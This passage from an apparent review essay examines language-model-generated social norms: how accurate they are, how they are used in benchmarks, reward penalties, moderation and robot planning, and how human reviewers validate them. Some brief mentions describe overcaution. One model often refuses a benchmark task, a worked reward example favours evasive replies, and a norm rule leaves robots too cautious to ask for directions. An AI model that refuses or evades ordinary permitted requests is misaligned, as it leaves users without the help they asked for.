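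The models were mostly poor at estimating how norms have changed. For 26 societies, the researchers also had ratings from a survey about twenty years earlier, and they prompted the models to estimate those. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios. The other three got it right for 46% to 52%, worse than the 56% they would have scored by always guessing that people had become more permissive. Part of the measured change may come from differences between the two surveys, but the result gives little reason to expect a model to detect outdated norms in its training text.

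### Knowing whom a norm covers

A generator can state a real norm and still be wrong about how widely it applies. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms. They had labeled each norm as universal or as specific to one of 49 countries, and people who knew each country confirmed the specific ones. For example, the ban on torture is universal, while the rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice is specific to China.

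When the models sorted norms into universal and specific, they misclassified at most 7.6% of the specific norms, but between 0.2% and 70% of the universal ones, depending on the model. The pattern reversed when the models were asked, one country at a time, whether a norm was specifically tied to that country. They almost never tied a universal norm to any country, but the worst model tied a third of the specific norms to at least one wrong country. The change of question probably explains much of this reversal, because it is easy to tell that a universal norm such as the ban on torture is not specifically Polish.

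The 70% is also less alarming than it looks. Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one that binds everybody whatever the local custom, but their prompt described it as one that "applies broadly across most human societies". A human right could bind every society even if most of them ignored it, so the two definitions can classify the same norm differently. Also, 156 of the 975 universal norms come from Social Chemistry 101, whose rules Forbes and colleagues attributed to English-speaking North America. Reviewers had confirmed that these norms were universal, but a model's choice to label one as specific may sometimes have been defensible.

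In the last test, GPT-5.5 wrote statements that got a norm's reach wrong, and the models judged whether each statement was accurate. Liang and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it accepted the error or added another. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task, the harmful share ranged from 29% to 51%. It depended heavily on the kind of error:

- When the statement presented a local norm as a rule for everyone, 4% to 17% of responses were harmful.
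- When it gave a local norm to the wrong country, 44% to 71% were.
- When it presented a universal norm as belonging to one culture, 48% to 87% were.

The low figures for the first kind are encouraging, because a bare rule of thumb makes that mistake easy. But the models were checking statements, and they may be less careful when writing them. The wrong-country figures may be too high. For example, Japanese etiquette also forbids standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that accepted a statement applying the Chinese rule to Japan would be right but could still count as harmful.

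Six models sorted at least 97% of the norms correctly, but each still gave harmful responses to 40% to 42% of the false statements in this test. A high score at sorting norms is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct a user who has one wrong.

### What accuracy would justify

If a future model estimated every society's average view without error, a reader could rely on it completely to learn what most people in Jaipur approve of. Whether the reader should act on the answer would still depend on the kind of norm.

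Almost the only reason to follow a convention, such as which side of an escalator to stand on, is that other people expect it, so someone who can predict those expectations perfectly needs no further authority. Much of politeness works similarly. If people in Jaipur see a second offer of food as courteous and a single offer as cold, a host there has good reason to offer twice, and a newcomer who followed an accurate statement of the norm would usually act appropriately.

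Moral norms are different, since people have reasons for them that don't depend on what others approve. An accurate report that most people in a district want to keep Roma families out would help a Roma family decide where to live, but it gives nobody a reason to help exclude them. As Talat and colleagues argued, asking more people there wouldn't change that. Liang and colleagues hold that some protections are binding regardless of local custom, though they acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions disagree. So an accurate report of the majority's view justifies deferring to it only to the extent that acting well consists in meeting people's expectations.

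*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found signs that people's judgments vary within a culture rather than following a single national norm. Even on matters of politeness, a guest who relies on the average view may therefore misjudge a particular host. The guest may also care less about what people approve of than about what happens after a mistake. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that social intelligence includes anticipating who will enforce a norm and how. A model could accurately predict how rude people find it to refuse a second helping without predicting whether a particular host will be hurt or will laugh.

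With current models, a newcomer to the United States has fairly good reason to believe a chatbot about what Americans generally find rude. Someone who asks whether interrupting is ruder in Finland than at home has much less reason to believe the answer. They can't tell this from the answer itself, because a model can write as confidently about talking as about kissing.

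## How generated norms become rules in products

A chatbot has to answer when a user asks how to deal with a talkative colleague, and a robot that needs directions has to choose whom to approach, if anyone. Designers therefore can't wait for researchers to survey every society before they settle questions of manners. But written norms are scarce, and Ziems and colleagues complained in 2022 that developers lacked "gold-standard judgments" for training chatbots to behave well. Generated norms are quick and cheap by comparison. NormSage needed only seconds per dialogue, and GPT-3 cost Fung and colleagues six cents per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at the time, while they paid their crowd workers $15 an hour.

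A research method can also be announced alongside a product. The post *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) announced both Google DeepMind's new robot models and a framework that automatically generates "constitutions", or plain-language rules for steering a robot. The post presents the framework as safety research that would let people "create, modify and apply" such rules, not as a feature of the new models.

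If a generator writes "It is rude to interrupt," a company could use the sentence to test or train a chatbot, moderate a forum or instruct a robot.

### As a test item

In Cultural Compass, Cheng and colleagues test whether chatbots' answers respect a list of norms. They create 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, with five scenarios, each written with and without the country's name. In one scenario the user challenges or breaks the norm, and in another the norm is irrelevant. For the norm about interrupting, a user might ask how to cut in on a colleague who never stops talking. One language model identifies the listed norms relevant to the prompt, and a second judges whether the chatbot's answer encourages or justifies breaking any of them.

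The researchers tried this on NormAd, an existing dataset of norms from many countries. When the prompt didn't name the country, the violation rate for norms between people was 22% for Gemini 2 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16%, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's to 7%. All three chatbots had lower rates for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. A language model judged the violations, and Cheng and colleagues say its judgments still need to be compared with those of human experts.

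The judge is instructed to check whether an answer violates a norm, but not whether the norm is true or has exceptions. According to one NormAd entry, leaving a little food on the plate in Egypt shows appreciation for the host. Cheng and colleagues explain that a chatbot would violate this norm "as stated in the dataset" by advising a visitor to finish the plate out of politeness. If some Egyptian families prefer an empty plate, a chatbot could lose marks for giving correct advice about them.

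The test also has to distinguish norms between people from norms for chatbots. Cheng and colleagues note that people may expect an AI system to be more deferential than a person, so a voice assistant that interrupts might offend someone who happily interrupts friends.

Developers try to improve their chatbots' test scores even though the scores aren't binding, so whoever chooses the test items has some indirect influence over what chatbots tell travelers.

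### As a training penalty

Ziems and colleagues planned to use the Moral Integrity Corpus to train "penalty models" for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program scores a chatbot's replies and adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the high-scoring ones. A penalty model would lower the scores of immoral replies. They gave no formula, but a simple version for a reply $a$ to a question $q$ would be

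$$R(q,a)=h(q,a)-\lambda\sum_k w_k\,d_k(q,a).$$

Here $h$ measures how helpful the reply is, $d_k$ is the probability that it conflicts with rule $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that rule, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rules count relative to helpfulness. The corpus provides most of the data for these terms through its severity and consensus ratings and a label for whether each reply agreed with the worker's rule.

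The exchange about smoking marijuana shows what such a penalty would do. The chatbot says it smokes to relax, which conflicts with the rules against harmful substances and breaking the law. A disapproving reply would conflict with the other two rules, which permit recreational drugs and any medical treatment that works. Suppose the two prohibitions have weights of 3 and 2, and the two permissions have weights of 1 and 1.5. The original reply then loses $5\lambda$ points, the disapproving one loses $2.5\lambda$, and a reply that avoids the subject loses nothing. Training would favor evasion unless the helpfulness score made up for it. Evasion does little harm when someone asks whether a chatbot smokes, but someone who asks whether to interrupt a bullying relative needs a real answer.

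The weights determine which rule wins, and they would be based on American workers' guesses about worldwide opinion. Ziems and colleagues also merged the three lowest levels of agreement when they trained the model that estimates consensus, so a rule that almost nobody accepts had the same label as one that half the world accepts.

Training also slightly changes the chatbot's numerical weights without storing the sentence "It is rude to interrupt" as an entry that anyone could look up. A user in Lucknow might notice that the chatbot discourages interrupting, but could not tell which rule was responsible, or whether any rule was. The penalty still affects all users in every country where the company offers the chatbot.

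### As a moderation rule

NormSage's grounding step classifies a conversation as following a norm, breaking it or being unrelated to it. It can also detect violations of any norm a user supplies, and it takes 3.8 seconds per dialogue. Fung and colleagues tested it on 100 examples divided about evenly among the three categories. It was right 68% of the time when it classified the dialogue as a whole, and 80% when the prompt specified whose lines to classify. The speaker matters because one person may break a norm while another objects. In the scene from *Citizen Khan*, a moderator would want to flag Mr. Khan but not the manager he talks over.

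Detection would be harder on a real forum, because most comments break no rule. Suppose 20 comments in 1,000 are rude, and the detector is right about 80% of the rude comments and 80% of the others. If its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong answers, it wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would then flag 16 rude comments and 98 innocent ones. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but the problem remains whenever violations are rare.

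OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models that classify text using written policies supplied at the time of use. A forum owner could put a generated norm into such a policy without training a model. In OpenAI's internal test, a model gets credit for a text only if its answers match the reference labels for every policy supplied. This strictly tests how faithfully the model applies policies, but a model could pass with a policy based on a norm that nobody on the forum holds.

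Moderation rules affect the people whose comments are removed, and a rule written for strangers may be applied to friends who always talk over one another. Ziems and colleagues leave moderation to "domain experts" at a later stage, and hope for a system that is sensitive to political differences. Fung and colleagues likewise describe NormSage as a tool for experts to work with. When two rules conflict, the expert would still have to choose which one to enforce, and the norm statements don't help with that.

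### As a cue to a robot

Zhao and colleagues built NormAct to test whether AI models that plan a robot's actions follow norms that their instructions leave out. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, the robot can finish an ordinary task either politely or rudely. To compare different kinds of help, the researchers gave one planner, Gemini 3 Pro, the same scenes with different text added to the instructions:

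| Text added | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a large collection | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A machine-generated cue for the scene | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A person's description of the scene, with no norm | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The applicable rule, written by a person | 70.4% | 59.6% |

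The generated cues more than doubled compliance, which is a strong argument for using them. The general norms barely helped, although they came from a collection of more than 150,000 entries. A description of who and what was in the scene raised compliance almost as much as the rule did, so the planner may already have encoded many of the norms but failed to detect that they applied. But the researchers didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the comparison may understate how useful large collections can be.

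Zhao and colleagues warn that incorrect cues may misdirect a robot's actions, and one of their experiments illustrates the risk. They withheld the image from the cue generator, so it wrote its cue from the task alone, while the planner still saw the scene. The planner followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes, more often than with no cue, but it both followed the norm and finished the task in only 15.8%, less often than with no cue.

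Even a correct rule can make a robot worse at its task. In the scenes about interrupting, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions while some people are talking and someone else nearby is free. The researchers tested three planners on these scenes, with and without a rule against casually interrupting people in conversation. Without the rule, the planners avoided interrupting in 68.7% of trials, and both avoided interrupting and asked somebody in 56.0%. With it, they avoided interrupting in 92.7% of trials but did both in only 42.7%. The share of trials in which the robot interrupted nobody but failed to ask for directions rose from about 13% to 50%. The rule did not mention that the robot could ask the person who was free.

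A robot's manners affect whoever is nearby, including people who never agreed to use it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying such a system involve the affected communities, have the system estimate its own uncertainty, and give it something safe to do when it is unsure. There is still some time to work on this. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that most robots in use are still industrial machines built for a single task, but that about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements, as the same paper points out, and the NormAct cue generator was far less reliable than that.

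### The case for an explicit list

Designers can reply that a product still follows or breaks social norms when none are listed. Across the three NormAct planners, the robot reached its goal but broke the norm in 779 of the 1,650 trials without a cue. The planners never put a borrowed mop back or washed a plate they had used. Chatbots tend to default to something close to American norms when no country is given. If a product will impose someone's norms anyway, it seems better to write them down where people can object.

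The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, makes a similar case for openness. OpenAI publishes the rules to increase transparency and "invite public discussion", says it will keep updating them in response to feedback, and has placed them in the public domain. Someone who thinks a rule is wrong can quote it and propose a better one, which is impossible with behavior a model learned from billions of web pages. The comparison with generated norms is imperfect, because a company is clearly responsible for the rules it publishes as its own, whereas it may be unclear who is responsible for a norm that a model generated.

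How far this argument applies depends on how the company uses the list. A forum that moderates by written policy can show the policy to the person whose comment it removed. A robot's maker can store each cue and read it after a complaint. If the company uses the list as a training penalty for a chatbot, users have no rule to dispute unless the company also publishes the rules it trained on. Publication alone may not be enough, since few people would read NormSage's 20,500 norms. Most people would notice a bad norm only when it affected them, and would then need a way to find it in the list.

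A list of norms can also come to seem authoritative just because people keep using it. The rules in Social Chemistry 101 began as the opinions of 137 crowd workers and then went into Delphi's training data. Ziems and colleagues later gave their own workers a search bar for looking up the same rules as examples, and after that the rules went into SCOPEBENCH's list of universal norms. Reviewers confirmed the rules that SCOPEBENCH used, but the earlier projects used them without first establishing how widely people held them.

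The same could happen outside research. If several companies trained their chatbots to pass the test item about leaving food on the plate in Egypt, a visitor who asked two chatbots might take their agreement as independent confirmation. If enough visitors then left food on their plates, hosts might come to expect it, and the statement would become true because people had believed it. This is speculation, since none of these projects studied what happened to a norm in wider use.

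The worry is a reason to be careful with lists, but a poor reason to prefer unwritten defaults, which also spread through use and are harder to notice. It is most serious when a company trains a model on a list before anyone has had a chance to dispute it. If Egyptian readers showed that the statement about leaving food was wrong, a researcher could delete it from the test in a minute, and a forum could change its policy the same day. But a company that had trained a chatbot on the statement would have to retrain it and check that its advice had changed.

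## Human validation and what reviewers can catch

One person working full time could read all 20,500 of NormSage's norms in only about three months, but how many false ones that person would notice is much less certain. Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes from the first.

### Four questions about one statement

"People checked the norms" can mean several things. A reviewer looking at NormSage's statement about Indian hosts could be answering any of these questions:

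- Is the sentence well formed? Any fluent reader can tell whether it makes sense and joins a judgment to an action.
- Does the group hold the norm? People who live in the group can answer this, though each of them knows only part of it. One woman from Jaipur can say what her relatives expect. If fifty people from Jaipur say what others there expect, their answers amount to a small survey.
- Should anyone endorse it? Living in the group is no qualification here. Residents may be the best witnesses to a local prejudice, but that gives them no special standing to approve of it. Whoever endorses a norm has to give reasons, and the people it would burden should have a say.
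- Is it safe in this use? This takes someone who knows the product and the people it affects. A dietitian might object to advice about pressing sweets on guests in an app for diabetics, though the same sentence would be harmless in a travel guide. Somebody has to repeat this check for each new use.

Published validations cover these questions unevenly. Fung and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate how well formed and how correct NormSage's norms were. The workers needed a good record on the site and native fluency in the conversation's language. For cross-cultural scenes, they also needed "basic familiarity with both cultures", which is a low standard for judging what Indian hosts expect of each other. Pujari and Goldwasser asked reviewers whether each generated description was relevant to its conversation. For SCOPEBENCH, Liang and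 colleagues asked whether a norm's label, universal or specific to one country, was reasonable. A reviewer could answer yes to either of these last two questions even if nobody holds the norm.

### A list or a generator

Reviewers can read every statement on a fixed list. They can't do this for a generator that writes new statements in use, because most of the statements don't exist yet, so they have to judge it from a sample. If a fraction $p$ of its statements are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in $n$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-p)^n$. The largest fault rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

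$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If reviewers check 300 statements and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that writes a million norm statements a day would produce about 10,000 faulty ones.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they catch only 70%, the limit rises to $3/(0.7n)$, or about 1.4% for the same sample. The generator can also have a low error rate overall but a high one for a particular country. If only three of the 300 statements concerned Nigeria, up to 63% of the generator's statements about Nigeria could be wrong. The result holds only for the model and mix of questions that the reviewers sampled. A company needs a new sample if it updates its model or if its users start asking about funerals instead of dinners.

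### What it would cost to read 20,500 norms

Fung and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and their workers took one to two minutes to compare norms for a scene. Validating a norm is a different task, and may take longer if the reviewer has to telephone an aunt. At 1.5 minutes each, though, one reviewer would need

$$20{,}500\times1.5\text{ minutes}\approx510\text{ hours},$$

which costs just under $8,000.

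Suppose that 10% of the norms are false and that a reviewer catches 70% of the false ones. The 10% is similar to the share of bad data that Pujari and Goldwasser say remained in their own collection after automated checks. The 70% is a guess. Under these assumptions, the list would contain 2,050 false norms, and 615 would remain after one reviewer checked it.

A second and third reviewer add less if they miss the same false norms as the first. The table shows how many false norms survive if a single objection removes a norm. In the middle column, a fifth of the false norms sound right to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest, which is again 70% of all false norms.

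| Reviewers | Mistakes independent | Some mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 615 | 615 | 615 |
| Two | 185 | 436 | 615 |
| Three | 55 | 413 | 615 |

The third reviewer removes about 130 more false norms if mistakes are independent, but only about 20 if reviewers share a blind spot. The middle column seems the most realistic, because language models tend to write false norms that sound plausible. Adding a reviewer with a different background is therefore often more useful than adding another similar one. For example, three Americans could all accept the made-up Finnish custom of bringing a host two loaves of bread, but a Finn would probably reject it.

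Removing a norm after one objection also removes true norms. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of the true norms, this rule would remove about 5,000 of the 18,450 true ones. Requiring two objections would reduce that loss to about 520, but would leave 443 false norms instead of 55.

The money for one reviewer to read the whole list might do more good in a survey. About 1,250 of NormSage's norms are specific to a culture. If 50 people from the relevant culture spent half a minute on each, the survey would take about 520 hours, roughly the same as the review. Finding those people would cost extra, but the survey would give the percentage of people who agree with each norm instead of one person's yes or no.

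### How suggestions change reviewers' answers

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes because they have all seen the same suggestion. The best evidence for this comes from a task unrelated to norms. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID pandemic and vaccines. For each excerpt, five people chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or the influence of friends and family.

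One group worked unaided. The others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, which they could ignore. Some saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags:", some in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI:", and some saw them already highlighted on the form.

By majority vote, unaided annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested, while annotators who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form highlighted the suggestions. Much of this agreement came from the shared suggestions, though researchers usually take agreement as a sign that labels are reliable. Seeing the suggestions could also alter a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, compared with 19 for those who saw the plain list.

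Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did no worse on simple comprehension checks, so they probably weren't just clicking through.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer would. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labels that people also chose) and recall $R$ (the share of people's labels that the model found):

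$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For one theme, health education and support, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. A norm generator could also get an inflated score if its graders start from its output.

The experiment doesn't show that suggestions made people less accurate. Choosing themes is a matter of interpretation, and a suggestion may remind someone of a theme they had overlooked. The annotators were crowd workers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that people with specialist knowledge might resist suggestions more. But someone who knows little about Jaipur is in a similar position to a crowd worker with an unfamiliar list of themes.

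Two biases could explain the shift. Anchoring is the pull of a suggestion a person has already seen, whoever made it, while automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The words "from AI" made no notable difference to how helpful people found the suggestions, and people adopted most of the suggestions with or without them. This fits anchoring better, since the words should have mattered if automation bias were the main cause. However, annotators who saw the heading without them may have guessed the source. In either case, telling reviewers that a model wrote a norm is unlikely to make their judgments independent of it.

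### Answering before seeing the statement

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers answer before they see the machine's output. This is easy with themes but harder with norms, because the norm statement is what they are reviewing. A reviewer could start from a situation instead: "A dinner guest in Jaipur declines a second helping. What do people there expect the host to do?" The reviewer would write an answer, estimate how many people in Jaipur would agree, and then see NormSage's sentence and say whether it matched.

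The organizer should count the first answer as the vote, because answering first doesn't stop people from changing their minds. In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of participants reversed their initial moral judgment after ChatGPT argued against it.

The question can also reveal the answer. Asking about a second helping hints that the group has a norm about it. It would help if someone other than the generator wrote the questions and included some situations in which the group has no particular norm.

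SCOPEBENCH offers an indirect test. Its reviewers saw each norm with its source and proposed label, then said whether they agreed with the label. All three reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the norms that Liang and colleagues kept. In a separate check, two annotators labeled 100 norms without seeing the proposed labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

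$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Half of the 100 norms were universal and half were specific, so the two annotators would have agreed on about 50 by chance, and they must have agreed on about 89. Any two of the original reviewers agreed on about 98% of the kept norms.

Anchoring would produce a gap in this direction, but there are other possible causes. Liang and colleagues had already discarded the norms whose labels reviewers rejected, which raises agreement among the rest. The two annotators also covered every country, whereas the original reviewers of a country's norms knew that country well. A proper test would randomly choose which reviewers in a single group see the proposed label.

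Researchers who study words already collect human and machine answers separately. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing a model's ratings of words with ratings that people gave separately. In their field, "norms" are average ratings of words, not social rules. Human and model ratings of how familiar English words are had a correlation of 0.8, or 0.9 after fine-tuning. If the people never saw the model's ratings, anchoring can't explain the agreement. However, they warn that a commercial model may have been trained on the human ratings, which would also make it look better than it is.

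### What majority agreement removes

Researchers usually settle disagreements between reviewers by counting votes, which tends to remove contested norms. For their 100-norm test of NormSage's self-check, Fung and colleagues kept only norms whose label at least three workers agreed on. The two models' scores of 81 and 82 out of 100 therefore come from norms people largely agreed on, and both models might do worse on contested ones.

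Liang and colleagues discarded 1,022 of their 4,345 candidates, or 23.5%, because fewer than two of the three reviewers confirmed the proposed label. Three people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so in most of these cases at least two reviewers presumably thought the label was wrong, although Liang and colleagues describe the cases as ambiguous ones that reviewers could not resolve. When they looked at some of the discarded norms, they found the borderline cases concentrated in hospitality, respect for family, and religious food customs, where a local custom expresses a widely shared value.

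NormSage's statement about Indian hosts is this kind of norm. Dropping such cases makes sense for a benchmark that needs a clear answer to every item, but in a travel guide it could remove much of what a visitor wants to know.

Majority voting also misrepresents how widely people hold the norms that remain. Suppose reviewers are random members of a group, a fraction $q$ of whom would confirm the norm. The chance that at least two of three reviewers confirm it is

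$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3.$$

A norm has a 97% chance of ending up on the list if 90% of the group would confirm it, a 65% chance if 60% would, and a 35% chance if 40% would. So a norm that most of the group would not confirm can still end up on the list, where it looks just like a nearly universal one. Publishing the votes would help readers tell them apart. Liang and colleagues do publish them for the norms they kept, 85 of which had a split vote.

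The makeup of the reviewer pool also matters. If a community makes up 10% of the reviewers and only its members recognize one of its norms, the formula gives that norm less than a 3% chance of getting two votes out of three. Having more reviewers from the same pool vote on each norm, still under majority rule, would lower that chance further. Fung and colleagues describe how they selected workers but give no breakdown of their backgrounds, so readers can't tell which communities' norms were at a disadvantage.

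### Local reviewers in two projects

Pujari and Goldwasser gave local reviewers two jobs, one of which was to organize the norms that GPT-3.5 had found in Chinese conversations. A program grouped similar descriptions of norms, and the reviewers picked out five to ten related ones, named the idea behind them, and recorded who should follow the norm, toward whom, and what would break it. The program then matched more descriptions to each norm, the reviewers marked good and bad matches, and the cycle repeated. This produced 35 broad norms, such as respect for authority, that together covered 64% of the descriptions. The reviewers discussed each norm until they agreed, which can correct misunderstandings but also means that their decisions weren't independent.

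People's other job was to measure errors. Three annotators separately judged the 726 descriptions used to test the automated checks, roughly 1% of the collection. Language models did the filtering, so people didn't read most of the descriptions that remained.

All three annotators grew up in mainland China, which qualifies them far better than basic familiarity would. But they were also all graduate students researching computational social science, so they may well have shared blind spots about, say, village weddings or factory canteens.

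SCOPEBENCH had much better coverage. Three people reviewed every candidate, and researchers who knew a country from living there reviewed its norms. Its weaknesses were that reviewers saw the proposed label and were asked how far a norm reaches, not whether people hold it. A list for travelers would need SCOPEBENCH's coverage and local knowledge, separate judgments like those Pujari and Goldwasser collected, and a direct question about what local people expect.

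### Norms that no model proposed

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *TECHNOHYBRIDISM*, study how wording produced by language models spreads once people adopt it and institutions write it into templates and style guides. They argue that people who validate machine-made text still decide what to accept, but they choose among options that a model proposed and that its developers had already limited through their choice of training data and settings. Better reviewing can't fully overcome this limit. If many organizations use the same few models, their reviewers will also tend to push the language in the same direction.

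A reviewer can delete a false norm from NormSage's list but won't notice a missing one unless something prompts them to think of it. In Pujari and Goldwasser's project, a Chinese norm that GPT-3.5 never described could not become one of the 35 norms, even if the annotators knew it well.

Organizers can partly fix this by asking people for norms before showing them any. Liang and colleagues did so for some of their material, asking residents to describe conduct that their culture accepts or rejects but outsiders might not know about. Developers could use the same method to measure what a generator leaves out. If 50 people in Jaipur each listed what they expect of a dinner host, and a third of the common answers were missing from the generator's list, the developers would know roughly how incomplete the list was.

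Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that reviewers' own standards may already reflect machine-made language, so human validation is "not a checkpoint outside the loop". This is less convincing for old customs. People in Jaipur, for example, learned how to treat guests mainly from their families, and no chatbot was involved. The argument is more plausible for new situations, such as whether it is rude to send a condolence note that a chatbot wrote, because people may first encounter the question in a chatbot's answer. The paper is conceptual, and Liapis and Panagopoulos say that most existing evidence concerns the spread of particular words and that there is no systematic evidence yet that machine-made wording has become a norm.

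### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For certain systems that identify people, *Article 14* also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate confirmation makes it less likely that the second person simply follows the first.

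None of this applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duty. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

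Most norm generators would probably fall outside the duty, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on whether it writes norms. A chatbot that tells tourists about Indian hosts is unlikely to count as high-risk. An employer's system that used generated norms to score applicants' manners in interviews probably would, and a robot might if it used norm cues to help keep people safe. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which may settle some of these cases.

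Even where Article 14 applies, it concerns oversight of a system in use and doesn't require anyone to ask people in Jaipur whether a statement about them is true. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act does require providers to make awareness of automation bias possible. They also find that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unequally between the companies that provide systems and those that use them. Schroeder and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since knowing that suggestions came from an AI did not stop annotators from adopting them. However, a warning or training might have more effect than a label.

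*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether a company meets the duty of human oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that someone reviewed a list of norms, and an experiment could show whether the review caught anything. For norms, the experiment needn't be very expensive. The organizer could measure the catch rate, instead of assuming it is 70%, by mixing 100 statements that a survey had found to be false into the reviewers' list and counting how many they rejected.

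## Provenance records and AI labels

In most recent experiments, telling readers that a machine wrote a text has hardly reduced its influence on them. An AI label also omits whose norm a statement describes and what evidence supports it, which are the things readers most need to know. A provenance record attached to the statement would include both, so people could check, correct and dispute the statement. However, no published experiment seems to have tested whether such a record makes people less inclined to follow the statement.

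### Two kinds of disclosure

An AI label shows that an AI wrote a sentence, but not whether the sentence reports what people in Jaipur, for example, said in a survey. If a language model wrote an accurate sentence from a survey of 2,000 households and a human travel writer made up a custom, only the accurate sentence would get an AI label.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) states that a source label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". It also describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the unlabeled ones more credible, even to people who have had the labeling policy explained to them. If a guidebook labeled only its machine-written sentences, readers might therefore be more likely to believe something its human writer made up.

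### A record for the Indian statement

The table's middle column shows what a record for NormSage's statement about Indian hosts could contain, based on what Fung and colleagues report. The last column shows what the record might contain if researchers surveyed people in Jaipur. The survey and its figures are invented.

| Field | NormSage's statement | After a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Group | "India", which GPT-3 inferred from a plot summary | Adults in Jaipur |
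| Source | Dialogue from the comedy *Outsourced* | Answers from 200 randomly chosen residents |
| Date | Film from 2006, sentence from 2022 | March 2026 |
| Language | English | Hindi |
| Model | GPT-3 (Davinci) | The model that worded the result |
| Prompt | Five lines of dialogue, the characters' cultures and a request for norms | The survey results and a request for one sentence |
| Number of raters | None reported for this sentence | 200 |
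| Disagreement | Not measured | 68% say most people there expect a second offer; 41% think a host ought to make one |
| Validator | GPT-3, checking its own output | Two Jaipur residents who compared the sentence with the results |

NormSage's original sentence is that Indians think it polite to offer guests something to eat and drink whether or not they accept. Adding the details from the middle column changes it to "In 2022 GPT-3 inferred from a 2006 comedy that people in India consider it polite to always offer guests food and drink." Using the last column instead changes it to "In March 2026, 68% of 200 adults in Jaipur said that most people there expect a host to offer again after a guest declines, and 41% thought a host ought to."

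Both versions are reports, so a reader can believe either one and still offer guests food only once. They can also be wrong in ways a skeptic could check, for example if the survey reached only 40 people, while the bare sentence offers no such detail.

The two percentages in the last column measure different things, and a record that kept only one could mislead. If most people expect a second offer but fewer than half think a host ought to make one, Jaipur may be a little like the town of weary hosts, where people keep up a custom because each thinks the others value it. The number of raters matters too. For a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

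$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 6.5 percentage points for 68% of 200. With only 20 people it would be about 20 points, and the survey could hardly establish that a majority expects the second offer.

A chatbot can't put nine fields into every reply. It could give the group, the percentage and the date in the sentence itself and link to the rest, though most readers probably wouldn't follow the link.

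### Datasheets

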